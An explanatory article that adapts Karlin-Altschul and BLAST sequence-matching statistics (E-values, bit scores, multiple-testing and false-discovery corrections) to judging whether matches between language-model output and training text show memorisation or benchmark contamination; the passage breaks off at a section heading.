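# Karlin-Altschul statistics and the significance of matches between language-model output and training text

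## What a text match can show, and the terms needed to judge it

Karlin-Altschul statistics are a method for judging whether a resemblance between two sequences could be a coincidence. The method converts a match's score into the number of equally good matches expected by chance in a search of the same size. Biologists have used it since 1990 to compare proteins and DNA. Researchers who study language models, the AI systems that generate text by predicting it piece by piece, now have a similar problem. When they find stretches of a model's output in the text it learned from, they need to judge whether those matches could be coincidences.

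Suppose a language model writes an answer of 1,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. An investigator compares the answer with a corpus, or large body of text, of five trillion tokens and finds a passage that matches a 30-token stretch of the answer in all but two words. The investigator says that the model memorised the passage.

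*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that already searches on this scale. It compares the answers of OLMo, a family of open language models, with the models' full training data, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds only exact matches, so in the case above it could find at most the fragments on either side of the changed words. The New York Times brought the investigator's claim to court in December 2023, when it sued OpenAI over the use of its articles. A blog post by Stanford AI Lab describes the 127-page exhibit of articles that GPT-4 reproduced when given their opening sentences.

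The investigator's claim conflates three questions: whether a match this good would be expected by chance in a search this large, whether the passage reached the model through training, and whether the match shows memorisation. Answering one does not settle the others. If the user pasted the passage into the prompt, the match is not a coincidence, but training had nothing to do with it. Or the passage may be in the training data, but the model would have written the same words without it because they are the obvious way to finish the sentence. Karlin-Altschul statistics directly address only the first question.

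### Aligning two texts

The query is the text an investigator searches for, such as the model's answer in the opening case or a test question in other investigations. The corpus searched should be the model's training data, but many developers keep theirs private, so outsiders search a substitute such as a public collection of web pages. A match in a substitute shows that the passage exists somewhere, but not that it was in the training data.

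A match can pair any starting point in the query with any starting point in the corpus. The search space is the number of such pairs, about five quadrillion for a query of 1,000 tokens and a corpus of five trillion. This number depends a little on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because two tokenizers can split the same sentence differently. For instance, the count of 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo's training data comes from the tokenizer of Llama 2, a model from another family.

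An investigator looks for the stretch where the answer and the corpus agree best, rather than for overall resemblance. A local alignment pairs a stretch of one sequence with a stretch of the other, position by position, with the stretches chosen to make the score as high as possible. Suppose the query is "he lit the brass lamp again" and the corpus contains "At dusk she lit the old lamp again and went below." Each pair of words that match adds one point, and each pair that differ subtracts one.

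| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | he | lit | the | brass | lamp | again |
| Corpus | she | lit | the | old | lamp | again |
| Points | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

All six pairs together score 2. Leaving out "he" and "she" raises the total to 3, the highest for any stretch. "Lit the" and "lamp again" score only 2 each. The best local alignment therefore runs from "lit" to "again". It includes the mismatched adjectives because they subtract one point, while the two matches after them add two. The sum of the points, here 3, is the raw score.

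If the corpus had read "lit the lamp again", the pairing would need a blank, which biologists call a gap, opposite "brass", and the scoring scheme would need a penalty for gaps. A near-verbatim match is a local alignment in which most tokens agree and a few are changed, added or missing. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between two passages as the smallest number of token substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. In the opening case that distance is two, if each changed word is a single token. Under the one-point scheme the match has 28 agreements and two differences, so it scores 26 out of a possible 30. To judge whether 26 is a high score, we need to know how often unrelated texts reach it.

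### Where the method comes from

Molecular biologists faced this problem first. A resemblance to a known protein often gives the earliest clue to what a newly sequenced gene does. As databases grow, finding such a resemblance becomes more likely, but so does finding an accidental one. Karlin and Altschul (1990), in *Methods for assessing the statistical significance of molecular sequence features*, set out to determine when a striking pattern could have arisen "simply by chance". Earlier theory covered problems such as the longest run of agreement with a fixed number of errors. Karlin and Altschul's theorem allowed mismatches to differ in degree, so that swapping two similar amino acids could be penalized less than swapping two dissimilar ones, and gave an explicit formula. *Basic Local Alignment Search Tool* (Altschul, Gish and colleagues, 1990) introduced BLAST, a fast program for searching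 sequence databases that uses the theorem to estimate how high a score must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation. BLAST looks for local rather than whole-sequence alignments because distantly related proteins may share only isolated regions. A model's answer and a web page may also share only isolated passages.

### What "by chance" means

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the effect of interest is absent. Here the null hypothesis is that no copying connects the query with the corpus. Calculations also require a chance model, an assumed process that produces matches without copying. *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores*, a tutorial from NCBI, which maintains BLAST, lists three options: real but unrelated sequences, real sequences shuffled to keep their composition but not their order, and artificial sequences generated at random. Mathematical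 results like Karlin and Altschul's use artificial sequences, and the simplest model draws each letter independently from the same distribution.

The choice of random model matters a great deal for text. Anyone who has read "the United States of" can guess the next word, but a model that draws each token independently ignores that context. A phrase that would be very unlikely under such a model may be ordinary English. Even for proteins, Karlin and Altschul called their random model "only a reference standard" and thought the theorem best suited to showing that chance could explain a score. If random tokens would often match as well as the passage in the opening case, the match gives the investigator no evidence of memorisation. If they almost never would, the investigator has ruled out random tokens but still has to consider common phrases and shared sources before concluding that the model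 memorised the passage.

Test results are commonly reported as a P-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The calculation assumes that the model did not copy, so a P-value of 0.001 does not mean there is a 99.9 per cent probability that it did. Interpreting a P-value also requires knowing how many comparisons were made. Altschul and colleagues note that a match with a P-value of 0.001 may be surprising between two particular proteins, but a search through 10,000 sequences is likely to turn up ten such matches by chance. The passage in the opening case was the best match in five trillion tokens, not a match with a single document the investigator had chosen in advance.

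BLAST instead reports an E-value, the average number of chance matches expected to score at least as high in a search of the given size. An E-value of 20 for the 30-token match would mean that about twenty equally good matches should turn up without any copying, so finding one would not be evidence of copying. An E-value of one in a billion would rule out coincidence of the kind the chance model describes. E-values and P-values are closely related. In NCBI's example, a search with an E-value of three has a 0.95 probability of producing at least one match. BLAST's designers preferred E-values because people grasp the difference between 5 and 10 more easily than the difference between the corresponding P-values, 0.993 and 0.99995. Below about 0.01, the two numbers are nearly equal and can be used interchangeably.

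Statisticians now also use "e-value" for a different quantity, for which larger values are stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. The paper *E-values* (2019) explains it as the result of a bet against that hypothesis. Someone stakes one dollar on terms that offer no average profit if the null hypothesis is true. If the dollar turns into a thousand, the null hypothesis looks doubtful. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines this e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one. An e-value of one in a billion therefore means that the bet lost almost everything, whereas the same number from BLAST is very strong evidence against chance. In what follows, E-value always means the BLAST expected count, for which smaller values are stronger evidence.

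### From a match to training, and from training to memorisation

If the E-value is tiny and the investigator also has good reason to rule out common phrasing as the explanation, something connects the answer with the passage. The connection may be training, the prompt, or a web search that the model ran while composing its answer. The answer and the passage may also share a third source, such as a proverb, a software licence or a much-quoted speech, that reached the model through other documents. Liu and colleagues, who built OLMoTrace, show the tool tracing the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" to training documents, but a great many people could have written that clause. They warn that users should not interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the output.

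Deciding whether a passage was "in" the training data requires a rule, even when the complete data is available. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that most work uses some version of a shared run, counting a text as present if it has enough consecutive tokens or characters in common with a training document. The number required varies. Suppose the two changed words in the opening case are the 11th and 21st tokens of the stretch. The longest unbroken match is then ten tokens, so the passage counts as present under a rule that requires eight but not under one that requires thirteen. In a scored alignment, a changed token lowers the score a little instead of ending the match, but the score still needs a cut-off.

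Memorisation is a property of the model, so comparing documents is not enough to establish it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and through these to every possible passage. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely describes memorisation as giving unusually high probability to specific sequences from the training data. The probability must be unusually high because a good model gives high probability to "five" after "one, two, three, four" whether or not it has seen that exact line. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the probability of a training passage with the probabilities the same model gives to similar passages it never saw. Only the excess over that baseline counts as evidence of memorisation. Text known to be absent from the training data can also serve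 as control text for alignments, since it shows how high scores get without copying.

A "repeat after me" prompt shows why the comparison is needed. If a user supplies a paragraph and asks for it back, a capable model will return it word for word. The paragraph may well be in the training data, and the match will be as long as the paragraph itself, but the model would have done the same with a paragraph written that morning. Stanford AI Lab frames the issue as a counterfactual question about what the model would have written if it had not been trained on the passage. The investigator in the opening case cannot answer that question because they looked at only one output and none of the model's probabilities.

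A search that finds no match is also weak evidence that the model memorised nothing. As Cooper and colleagues explain, a model can memorise a passage that no prompt reliably brings out. When a model does reproduce a memorised passage in response to a prompt, researchers call this extraction. In experiments, they usually try to cause it by supplying the passage's opening words.

Benchmark contamination is a different accusation, but it is investigated with the same kind of search. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for measuring what models can do, and contamination is the presence of those questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The query is therefore a test item, not necessarily something the model wrote. A convincing match in the model's actual training data nearly proves contamination, even without evidence of memorisation. It does not show that the copy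 raised the model's test score, because a model may benefit from having seen a question it could never recite, or gain nothing from one that appeared once among trillions of tokens. A match can also be a coincidence, because test questions often use stock wording such as "which of the following statements is true", which appears in a great many documents unrelated to the test.

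## From a raw score to an expected number of chance matches

Suppose an investigator compares a query of m tokens with a corpus of n tokens and finds a match with raw score S. The Karlin-Altschul formula gives the E-value of the match:

E = K m n e^(−λS)

The product m n is the search space. The constants lambda (λ) and K depend on the scoring scheme and on how common each token is. NCBI explains the formula informally. Doubling the length of either text doubles the number of places where a match could occur, so it should double E. A match that scores 2S must in effect score S twice in a row, so E should fall exponentially as the score rises.

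The formula assumes that tokens are drawn independently and that alignments have no gaps. Karlin and Altschul developed the theory for the letters of DNA and proteins, but the same argument applies to tokens.

### Unbroken runs

Exact matches are the easiest case, and the mathematics for them began with coin tossing. If a coin lands heads with probability p, a run of L heads begins at any given toss with probability p^L. In n tosses, a run could begin at about n places, so the expected number of runs is about n × p^L. The longest run should be close to the length at which this number equals one, which is the logarithm of n to the base 1/p. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, that is about ten heads. Under the Erdős-Rényi law of 1970, the ratio of the longest run to this logarithm tends to one as n grows.

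Comparing two sequences position by position is the same problem, with agreements in place of heads. Here p is the collision probability, the chance that two letters drawn independently are the same. It equals the sum of the squared letter frequencies. For four equally common letters, p is 4 × (1/4)², or 1/4.

A search also lets one sequence slide along the other. Arratia and Waterman (1985), in *An Erdős-Rényi Law with Shifts*, proved that sliding doubles the length of the longest match between two random sequences of length n, because a match can begin at any of n² pairs of positions instead of n. They illustrate this with two DNA sequences of 18 letters, whose longest match is three letters (TCT) without sliding, while sliding one sequence two places gives a match of six (TGAAGC).

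To turn this into an expected count, multiply the m n pairs of starting positions by the probability p^L that the next L letters all agree. The result is a little too high, because a run of 18 agreements contains four overlapping stretches of 15 and so counts four times in a search for runs of 15. Arratia, Gordon and Waterman (1986), in *An Extreme Value Theory for Sequence Matching*, calculated that such clusters have an average size of 1/(1 − p). They avoided the repetition by counting a run only where the pair of letters just before it disagrees, which has probability 1 − p. The expected number of separate runs of at least L letters is then

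E = m n (1 − p) p^L

Suppose, for illustration, that two tokens drawn at random agree one time in a hundred. The search space in the opening case was five quadrillion. Independent tokens would produce on average about 0.5 unbroken matches of eight tokens or more, 0.00005 of ten or more, and 0.00000000005 of thirteen or more. Under this chance model, a rule that counts any eight shared tokens as evidence of copying could give a false positive in up to half of such searches, while a thirteen-token rule almost never would.

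### Scores that allow for disagreements

Karlin and Altschul asked how high the total score for any stretch of an alignment would rise by chance. In two random DNA sequences where the four letters are equally common, aligned letters agree a quarter of the time. If each agreement scores +1 and each disagreement scores −1, the average score per pair of letters is 1/4 − 3/4, or −1/2.

The theorem requires that at least one possible pairing have a positive score and that the average score of a random pair be negative. Without a positive score, no stretch can total more than zero, even in identical texts. If the average is positive, length alone produces high scores. In the DNA example, raising the reward for an agreement to four points makes the average +1/4, so two unrelated sequences of 1,000 letters would score about 250 when aligned along their full length. The best alignment would tend to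 be the whole sequence, regardless of content. With a reward of three points, the average is exactly zero, and the best score along any one pairing of the sequences grows as the square root of their length. When the average is negative, the best chance score grows only as the logarithm of the length, so a real match can stand out.

Lambda is the positive number that solves

Σ p_i p_j e^(λ s_ij) = 1

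where p_i and p_j are the probabilities of letters i and j, s_ij is the score for pairing them, and the sum runs over all possible pairs. Zero is always a solution as well, but the two conditions guarantee exactly one positive solution. In the DNA example the equation is

(1/4) e^λ + (3/4) e^(−λ) = 1

The positive solution has e^λ = 3, so lambda is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

The running total along one pairing of the two DNA sequences shows why lambda controls how quickly high scores become rarer. Let r be the probability that the total ever rises one point above its starting value. The first pair agrees with probability 1/4, which raises the total by one point. Otherwise the total drops a point and must then climb two points, one after the other, which has probability r². So r = 1/4 + (3/4) r², and the solutions are 1 and 1/3. Because the total drifts downwards, a climb is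 not certain, so r = 1/3. To climb S points, the total must make S one-point climbs in succession, which has probability (1/3)^S = e^(−λS).

A betting argument extends the result to any valid scoring scheme. A gambler starts with one dollar, and each pair of letters multiplies the gambler's money by e^(λs), where s is the pair's score. In the DNA example, an agreement triples the money and a disagreement cuts it to a third. The equation for λ makes the average multiplier one, so the game is fair. When the running score reaches S, the gambler holds e^(λS) dollars. In a fair game, the probability of turning one dollar into e^(λS) dollars is at most e^(−λS), because otherwise the gambler would profit on average. *Sequence alignment*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, derives the same equation differently. The notes reset the running total to zero whenever it would turn negative, which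 leaves "islands" of positive score. They then assume that the frequency of high totals falls exponentially and show that this assumption is consistent only if λ solves the equation.

### What K corrects for

The quantity e^(−λS) applies to an alignment that reaches score S from one particular starting pair of letters. Multiplying it by mn would count many matches more than once, because an alignment that starts a few letters earlier or later often scores almost as well. The factor K reduces the total to the expected number of separate matches.

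K can be calculated directly in the DNA example. A match counts only if it starts where the running total has just reached a new low. The total falls by half a point per pair on average, so it sets a new low at about half of all pairs. From there it must climb S points without first reaching another new low, because the match would then be counted from that later point. A climb that first drops one point has S + 1 points to cover, which makes it a third as likely as a climb of S. Excluding these climbs leaves two thirds of the probability of climbing S points. K is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, which agrees with Karlin and Altschul's formula for this kind of scheme.

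Most scoring schemes require a computer to calculate lambda and K. Gertz (2005), in *BLAST Scoring Parameters*, describes how BLAST finds lambda by successive approximation and K by summing an infinite series until its terms become negligible. Gertz also gives shortcuts for special cases, including exact matching. If an agreement adds one point and a disagreement subtracts infinitely many, only unbroken runs of agreements can have a positive score. Lambda is then ln(1/p) and K is 1 − p, and the general formula reduces to the one for runs.

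### From an expected count to a probability

With lambda equal to ln 3 and K equal to 1/3, the formula for the DNA example simplifies to E = m n / 3^(S+1). For two random sequences of 1,000 letters each, it gives these values:

| Raw score | Bit score | E-value | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.4 | 5.6 | 0.996 |
| 12 | 20.6 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 25.4 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 0.000096 | 0.000096 |

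The P-values rest on a further result. The number of separate matches that score at least S approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events that are nearly independent of one another. If the average number is E, the probability of finding none is e^(−E), so the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−E)

The Poisson distribution can also be used to judge several moderate matches together. Karlin and Altschul did this within a single sequence when they scored a fruit-fly protein for clusters of positive charge. The best cluster had a P-value of about 0.034. But the protein had three separate clusters above a lower threshold, and a random sequence would average only 0.337. The probability of three or more by chance was about 0.005, which is stronger evidence than the best cluster alone. An investigator who finds several moderate matches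 between an answer and a corpus could apply the same reasoning if the matches are independent under the chance model.

The same result gives the distribution of the best match's score. The best match scores below S exactly when no match reaches S, which has probability e^(−E), or exp(−K m n e^(−λS)). The best score therefore follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest of many random values. It peaks at the score where E equals one, about 11.6 in the table's example. Making one of the sequences ten times longer raises the peak by only 2.1 points and leaves the spread unchanged.

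The upper tail of a Gumbel distribution is much heavier than that of a bell curve, so according to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, it is misleading to judge a score by how many standard deviations it lies above the average. The probability of a value at least five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million under a bell curve, but about 1 in 1,100 under a Gumbel distribution.

Because the length of a run is a whole number, the Gumbel distribution fits exact matches only approximately. *An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs* (Gordon, Schilling and Waterman, 1986) showed that the longest run of heads in n tosses behaves like the largest of n(1 − p) independent values from a continuous distribution, rounded down. The rounding matters more for text than for DNA, because one more matching DNA letter divides E by four, whereas one more matching token divides it by 100 if the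 collision probability is 1/100.

Arratia and colleagues checked the theory of runs against real DNA. They cut a virus's 48,502-letter genome into 36 segments of equal length and compared them in pairs. For each pair they recorded the longest match with no mismatches, with up to one, and so on up to six. The 630 results centred closely on the predicted lengths but were more spread out than predicted. In 21 cases the match was at least four letters longer than the predicted centre, while the theory implied only about five. Simulated random letters also gave too wide a spread. Arratia and colleagues therefore attributed much of the misfit to the segments being short, since the formulas become exact only as sequences grow without limit. Very small P-values depend on the far tail of the distribution, where the agreement was worst in this test.

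### Bit scores

A raw score means little without the scheme behind it. Doubling every reward and penalty doubles the score of every alignment without changing the evidence. Lambda halves at the same time, so the product λS stays the same. The bit score uses this fact to put all schemes on a common scale:

S′ = (λS − ln K) / ln 2

With this definition the main formula becomes E = m n / 2^S′, and each extra bit halves the expected number of chance matches. The opening case has five quadrillion pairs of positions, or about 2^52, so a match needs a score of about 52 bits for an E-value of 1 and about 62 bits for an E-value of 0.001.

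### The kind of match a scheme detects best

Multiplying the probability of each pairing by e^(λs), where s is the pairing's score, gives a second set of probabilities, which Karlin and Altschul call target frequencies. They add up to one because the equation for lambda sets their sum to one. In the DNA example, the probability of an agreement is multiplied by 3, from 1/4 to 3/4, and the probability of a disagreement is divided by 3, from 3/4 to 1/4.

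Their second theorem explains the name "target frequencies". In a long random sequence, the letters inside the highest-scoring stretches occur with these frequencies instead of their usual ones. Karlin and Altschul had a proof for a single sequence and conjectured it for alignments of two. Dembo, Karlin and Zeitouni later proved, in *Critical Phenomena for Sequence Matching with Scoring* (1994), that the proportions of paired letters in the best alignment do converge to fixed values. In the DNA example, the best chance alignments agree at about 75 per cent of their positions. O'Reilly's *Nucleotide Scoring Schemes* (2012), an appendix to a handbook on BLAST, gives the same figure for +1/−1 scoring, with the caveat that it is exact only for ungapped alignments of infinitely long sequences.

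High-scoring chance matches in the DNA example tend to have about 75 per cent agreement because there are so many ways to arrange the agreements and disagreements. A score of 20 can come from an unbroken run of 20 agreements, which has a probability of about one in a trillion at any given place. It can also come from a stretch of 40 pairs with 30 agreements and 10 disagreements. Any one arrangement of the longer stretch is far less likely than the unbroken run, but there are about 850 million arrangements, which together are about 45 times as likely as the run.

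Turning the definition round gives a formula for the scores themselves. If q_ij is the target frequency of a pairing, then

s_ij = (1/λ) ln( q_ij / (p_i p_j) )

Each score is a log-odds score, the logarithm of a ratio: the pairing's frequency in the target kind of match divided by its frequency by chance. Every scheme that meets the theorem's two conditions has this form, even if its designer chose the numbers by intuition. Because the scores are logarithms, adding them across an alignment is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. In the DNA example, a match that scores 20 is 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, times as probable among alignments with 75 per cent agreement as among random pairs.

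A scheme is therefore best at separating from chance those matches whose pairings occur with its target frequencies. The natural way to design one is to collect genuine matches, measure how often each pairing occurs in them, and take logarithms. Margaret Dayhoff's group had already built a widely used set of protein scores this way, from closely related proteins in more than 70 superfamilies. Karlin and Altschul's theorem supported the approach, although they thought better estimates of the frequencies could improve the scores.

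The same +1/−1 scheme has a different target when it scores text. If two random tokens agree one time in a hundred, e^λ is 99 and the target frequency of agreements is 99 per cent, so the scheme works best for copies with about one changed token in a hundred. The match in the opening case agrees at 28 of its 30 positions, or 93 per cent. A scheme that adds two points for an agreement and subtracts one for a disagreement suits that match better, because its target is about 90 per cent. To choose the scores properly, an investigator would need a collection of known near-copies and a count of how often their tokens differ.

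### When matches overlap or cluster

The formula P = 1 − e^(−E) requires matches to be nearly independent, and they often are not. *Compound Poisson approximation for regularly varying fields with application to sequence alignment* (2018) describes the most common kind of dependence, in which extreme scores occur in clusters along the same pairing of the sequences. The number of these clusters still approaches a Poisson distribution, and K already accounts for the clustering. Other kinds of dependence are harder to remove. For example, a query containing a common phrase may match thousands of places in the corpus, while a query without it may match none.

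Expected counts remain correct in all these cases. The number of matches is a sum over pairs of positions, where each pair counts as one if a match starts there and zero if not. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on one another. So if the probability for every pair is right, the expected total is right, however unevenly the matches are distributed.

The probability P of finding at least one match is never greater than the expected number of matches E. Every search that finds something finds at least one match, so the average number of matches per search is at least the proportion of searches that find something. Arratia and colleagues call this bound trivial and recommend it whenever the expected count is small.

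An extreme example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Compare 1,000 tosses of a fair coin with a sequence of 1,000 heads. Any two positions agree with probability 1/2, and the run formula gives an expected count of about 15 matches of length 15 or more. But a match that long exists only if the tosses contain a run of at least 15 heads, which happens with probability of about 0.015. When there is such a run, it matches in about 1,000 places, so the average is still about 15 even though more than 98 per cent of searches find no match that long.

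In *Critical Phenomena in Sequence Matching* (1985), Arratia and Waterman showed when such imbalances matter. If one sequence comes from a fair coin and the other from a biased one, sliding one sequence along the other doubles the length of the longest match only if the biased coin lands heads between about 11 and 89 per cent of the time. Outside that range, chance matches are shorter than the collision probability suggests. They can also be shorter when the sequences have unequal lengths and some letters are more common than others.

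A search of a training corpus is badly unbalanced in this sense. For 1,000 tokens against five trillion, the ratio of log m to log n is about 0.24. The Poisson result of Arratia and colleagues requires that ratio to approach one, and Karlin and Altschul assume that the two lengths grow at roughly equal rates. *Limit Distribution of Maximal Non-Aligned Two-Sequence Segmental Score*, which later derived the distribution of the best score for two sequences, considers sequences of equal length. But Karlin and Altschul note that without their restrictions the theorem overestimates the probability of a high score, so a match that looks significant is at least as surprising as its P-value implies.

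An investigator can avoid relying on limiting formulas by setting K to one. The probability of a climb of S points from a given starting pair is at most e^(−λS), by the betting argument. Summing over all pairs of positions bounds P by m n e^(−λS) for texts of any length. The corresponding bound for exact matches is m n p^L. When the collision probability is 1/100, these bounds exceed the more precise values by at most a few per cent.

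All of these bounds assume that the probability of a match at each pair of positions is right. Dependence between neighbouring words undermines this assumption, because the probability that ten words in a row agree is then no longer p^10. Dependence between different places in the corpus does not affect the bounds. Because of this weakness, Karlin and Altschul advise using the theorem mainly to show that chance can explain a score. For example, they analyse thrombomodulin, a human protein that helps to control blood clotting, in which one stretch of 24 letters contains an apparent cluster of six cysteines. With five points for a cysteine and −1 for any other letter, the stretch scores 12. But cysteine makes up 8.5 per cent of the protein, and a random sequence of the same length and composition has a probability of about 0.91 of containing a stretch that scores as high, so even a crude chance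 model shows that the cluster needs no special explanation.

A very small E-value depends more heavily on the model's assumptions. In the opening case, the near-verbatim match scored 26. With a collision probability of 1/100, the formula gives an E-value of about 6 × 10^(−37), compared with 5 × 10^(−5) for the longest unbroken run in the same passage. The scored alignment counts all 28 agreements, not just those in the longest run, but multiplying their probabilities is correct only if each word is independent of the one before.

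## How the size of the search enters, and what has to be counted

The search space, m n, corrects for the number of comparisons in a search, because every pair of starting positions is another opportunity for a good match to arise by chance. In NCBI's example, an alignment with a P-value of 0.0001 in a single trial has a P-value of about 0.1 if an investigator selected it as the best of 1,000 independent trials.

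Statisticians often handle this problem with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P-value by the number of tests. The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, even when the events depend on one another. In NCBI's example that sum is 1,000 × 0.0001, or 0.1, while the exact probability for independent trials is 0.095.

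Ochoa, Storey and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond the E-Value*, write the E-value as pN, where p is the P-value of one comparison and N is the number of comparisons. In the Karlin-Altschul formula, m n takes the place of N, and K e^(−λS) that of p. With K set to one, the formula amounts to a Bonferroni correction for m n pairs of starting positions. A smaller K also allows for the overlap between neighbouring matches, which Bonferroni ignores. Unlike a corrected P-value, the E-value can exceed one.

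The correction for corpus size grows slowly. If the corpus doubles, a match needs one more bit of score to be equally significant, and if the corpus becomes a thousand times larger, it needs about ten more. If two random tokens agree one time in a hundred, each matching token adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so ten bits equal about one and a half matching tokens.

### Documents, edges and unequal lengths

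A corpus consists of separate documents, just as a protein database consists of separate sequences. NCBI describes two ways that search programs account for this. FASTA calculates an E-value for the query and the matching sequence, then multiplies it by the number of sequences in the database. This treats every sequence as equally likely to be related to the query. BLAST instead multiplies that E-value by the total length of the database divided by the length of the matching sequence, which is equivalent to treating the database as one long sequence. This assumes that a sequence's chance of being related to the query is proportional to its length, on the grounds that long proteins often contain several distinct parts.

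Counting documents and counting tokens give the same E-value for a match in a document of average length, which is about 1,400 tokens in OLMo's training data. Compared with counting tokens, counting documents gives an E-value 100 times larger for a match in a 140,000-token novel and ten times smaller for a match in a 140-token forum post. Both conventions are valid because they allow the same total number of false matches and differ only in how they divide that total among the documents. But an investigator who calculated both E-values and reported the smaller could produce up to twice as many false matches as intended.

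For DNA, NCBI considers treating the database as one long sequence the only tenable convention, because the length of a record is largely arbitrary. Document length is largely arbitrary too, since one collection may store a novel as a single document while another stores the same text as forty separate chapters.

Treating the corpus as one long sequence slightly overstates the number of places where a match can start. A nine-token match cannot start in the last eight tokens of the query or of a document. Gertz describes how BLAST corrects for this edge effect. It subtracts a length adjustment, ℓ, from the query and from every sequence in the database:

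effective search space = (m − ℓ)(n − Dℓ)

Here D is the number of sequences, or documents. For alignments without gaps, ℓ is roughly the length of the best match expected by chance. For exact matches between a 1,000-token answer and a corpus of OLMo's size, with a collision probability of 1/100, ℓ is seven tokens, and the search space shrinks by about 1.2 per cent.

NCBI notes that the correction is usually negligible for sequences longer than about 200 letters. It matters more for short queries, such as test questions. In a 20-token question, a nine-token match can start at only 12 of the 20 positions, so an uncorrected E-value is about two thirds too high, which makes the match look less significant than it is.

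Very unequal lengths also make the formula conservative, as Karlin and Altschul warned. Suppose, as an artificial example, that one token makes up a tenth of all text and every other token is extremely rare. Two random tokens then agree about one time in a hundred, nearly always because both are the common token. A nine-token chance match will almost always be the common token nine times in a row. A 1,000-token query has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing such a run, but if it does, the run will match about 5,000 places in a corpus of five trillion tokens. The E-value is therefore 0.005, about 5,000 times the probability of finding any match. An investigator can get a more accurate figure by using the frequencies of the tokens in the query.

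### A nine-token threshold

In a search of five trillion tokens for a 1,000-token answer, a match needs about 52 bits for an E-value of 1. Lowering the E-value to 0.01 takes another 6.6 bits, for a total of about 59. With the illustrative collision probability of 0.01, a match of nine tokens reaches that total.

Nine tokens is too short a threshold for ordinary text. "It is important to note that there is no" has nine words, and any large collection of web pages contains it many times, so an answer that includes it will almost certainly match the corpus even if the model copied nothing.

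The nine-token threshold is too low because the chance model gives predictable words as much weight as surprising ones. If each matching token added two bits instead of 6.6, for instance, the threshold would be 30 tokens. Counting more comparisons cannot correct this, because the corpus would have to be 10^42 times larger to raise the threshold from nine tokens to 30 under the original model.

The chance model can cause problems even for proteins. *A BLAST from the past* re-examined BLAST's protein E-values by comparing how often they fell below common cut-offs with how often they should have. They fell below too often in so many cases that the paper did not report every case.

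### Counting every search

An investigator rarely searches only one answer. Suppose they try 100 prompts on five models and collect 20 answers to each prompt from each model. If each of these 10,000 answers is 1,000 tokens long, the query is effectively ten million tokens long. Ochoa and colleagues warn that E-values calculated separately for many searches usually need a further correction to be valid. The table shows the effect of larger searches, still with a collision probability of 0.01.

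| Search | Pairs of positions | Bits for an E-value of 0.01 | Matching tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one novel of 100,000 tokens | 10^8 | 33 | 5 |
| One answer, five trillion tokens | 5 × 10^15 | 59 | 9 |
| 10,000 answers, five trillion tokens | 5 × 10^19 | 72 | 11 |
| 10,000 answers, two corpora of five trillion tokens each | 10^20 | 73 | 11 |

Searches that find nothing also count, because any of them could have produced a match that the investigator would have reported. An investigator who keeps sampling until a match appears should count every attempt they were prepared to make. Others can check the correction for search size only if the failed searches are recorded.

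Choices about scoring also need a correction. BLAST has a method for one such choice, described by Gertz. In some searches it can join several alignments into a linked set and report the most significant set. Choosing the best among sets of different sizes is a form of multiple testing, so BLAST divides the E-value of a set of r alignments by a weight:

w = (1 − α) α^(r−1)

For ungapped searches α is 0.5, so the weights are 1/2 for a single alignment, 1/4 for a pair, 1/8 for a set of three, and so on. The E-value of a single alignment doubles because BLAST could have reported a larger set instead. Since the weights add up to one, the total expected number of false matches stays within the original allowance. An investigator who plans to try three scoring schemes can give each a weight of 1/3, which multiplies every E-value by three.

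Multiplying by the number of scoring options works only if the investigator lists them in advance. Someone who sees a promising match and then decides to ignore punctuation, or to reduce the penalty for a changed name, has no definite number to multiply by. They can avoid this by choosing the scoring rules on one set of outputs and applying them unchanged to another.

### The number of false matches and their proportion

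Multiplying by the number of comparisons controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false match in the whole investigation. This standard is suitable when one match could support an accusation. It may be too strict for a survey of how often a model copies, where a few false matches among hundreds of real ones would do little harm.

The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of reported matches that are false. Ochoa and colleagues estimate it by dividing the E-value at the cut-off by the number of matches reported. Suppose an investigator searches 10,000 answers with a cut-off that should let through five chance matches in total. The estimated false discovery rate is 1 per cent if the search finds 500 matches, and 83 per cent if it finds only six. Researchers who check thousands of benchmark items for contamination face the same choice of error rate.

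The weakest matches in a list are more likely to be false than the average one, so a low false discovery rate does not make every reported match reliable. Ochoa and colleagues compared 3.8 million proteins with 12,273 families of protein domains from the Pfam database, a total of 47 billion tests. Pfam's standard cut-offs typically corresponded to a false discovery rate of about 0.0004 among all accepted matches, but of about 0.025 for matches right at the cut-off. A borderline match was about 60 times as likely to be false as the average accepted match. An author whose book appears in a survey with a 1 per cent false discovery rate therefore cannot conclude that the match with their book is 99 per cent likely to be real.

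The false discovery rate also depends on the chance model. In the Pfam study, families with repetitive patterns produced more false matches than estimated, apparently because the model of random sequences fit them poorly. Lists, licences and other formulaic text could cause similar errors in a search of a training corpus.

### One named book or the whole web

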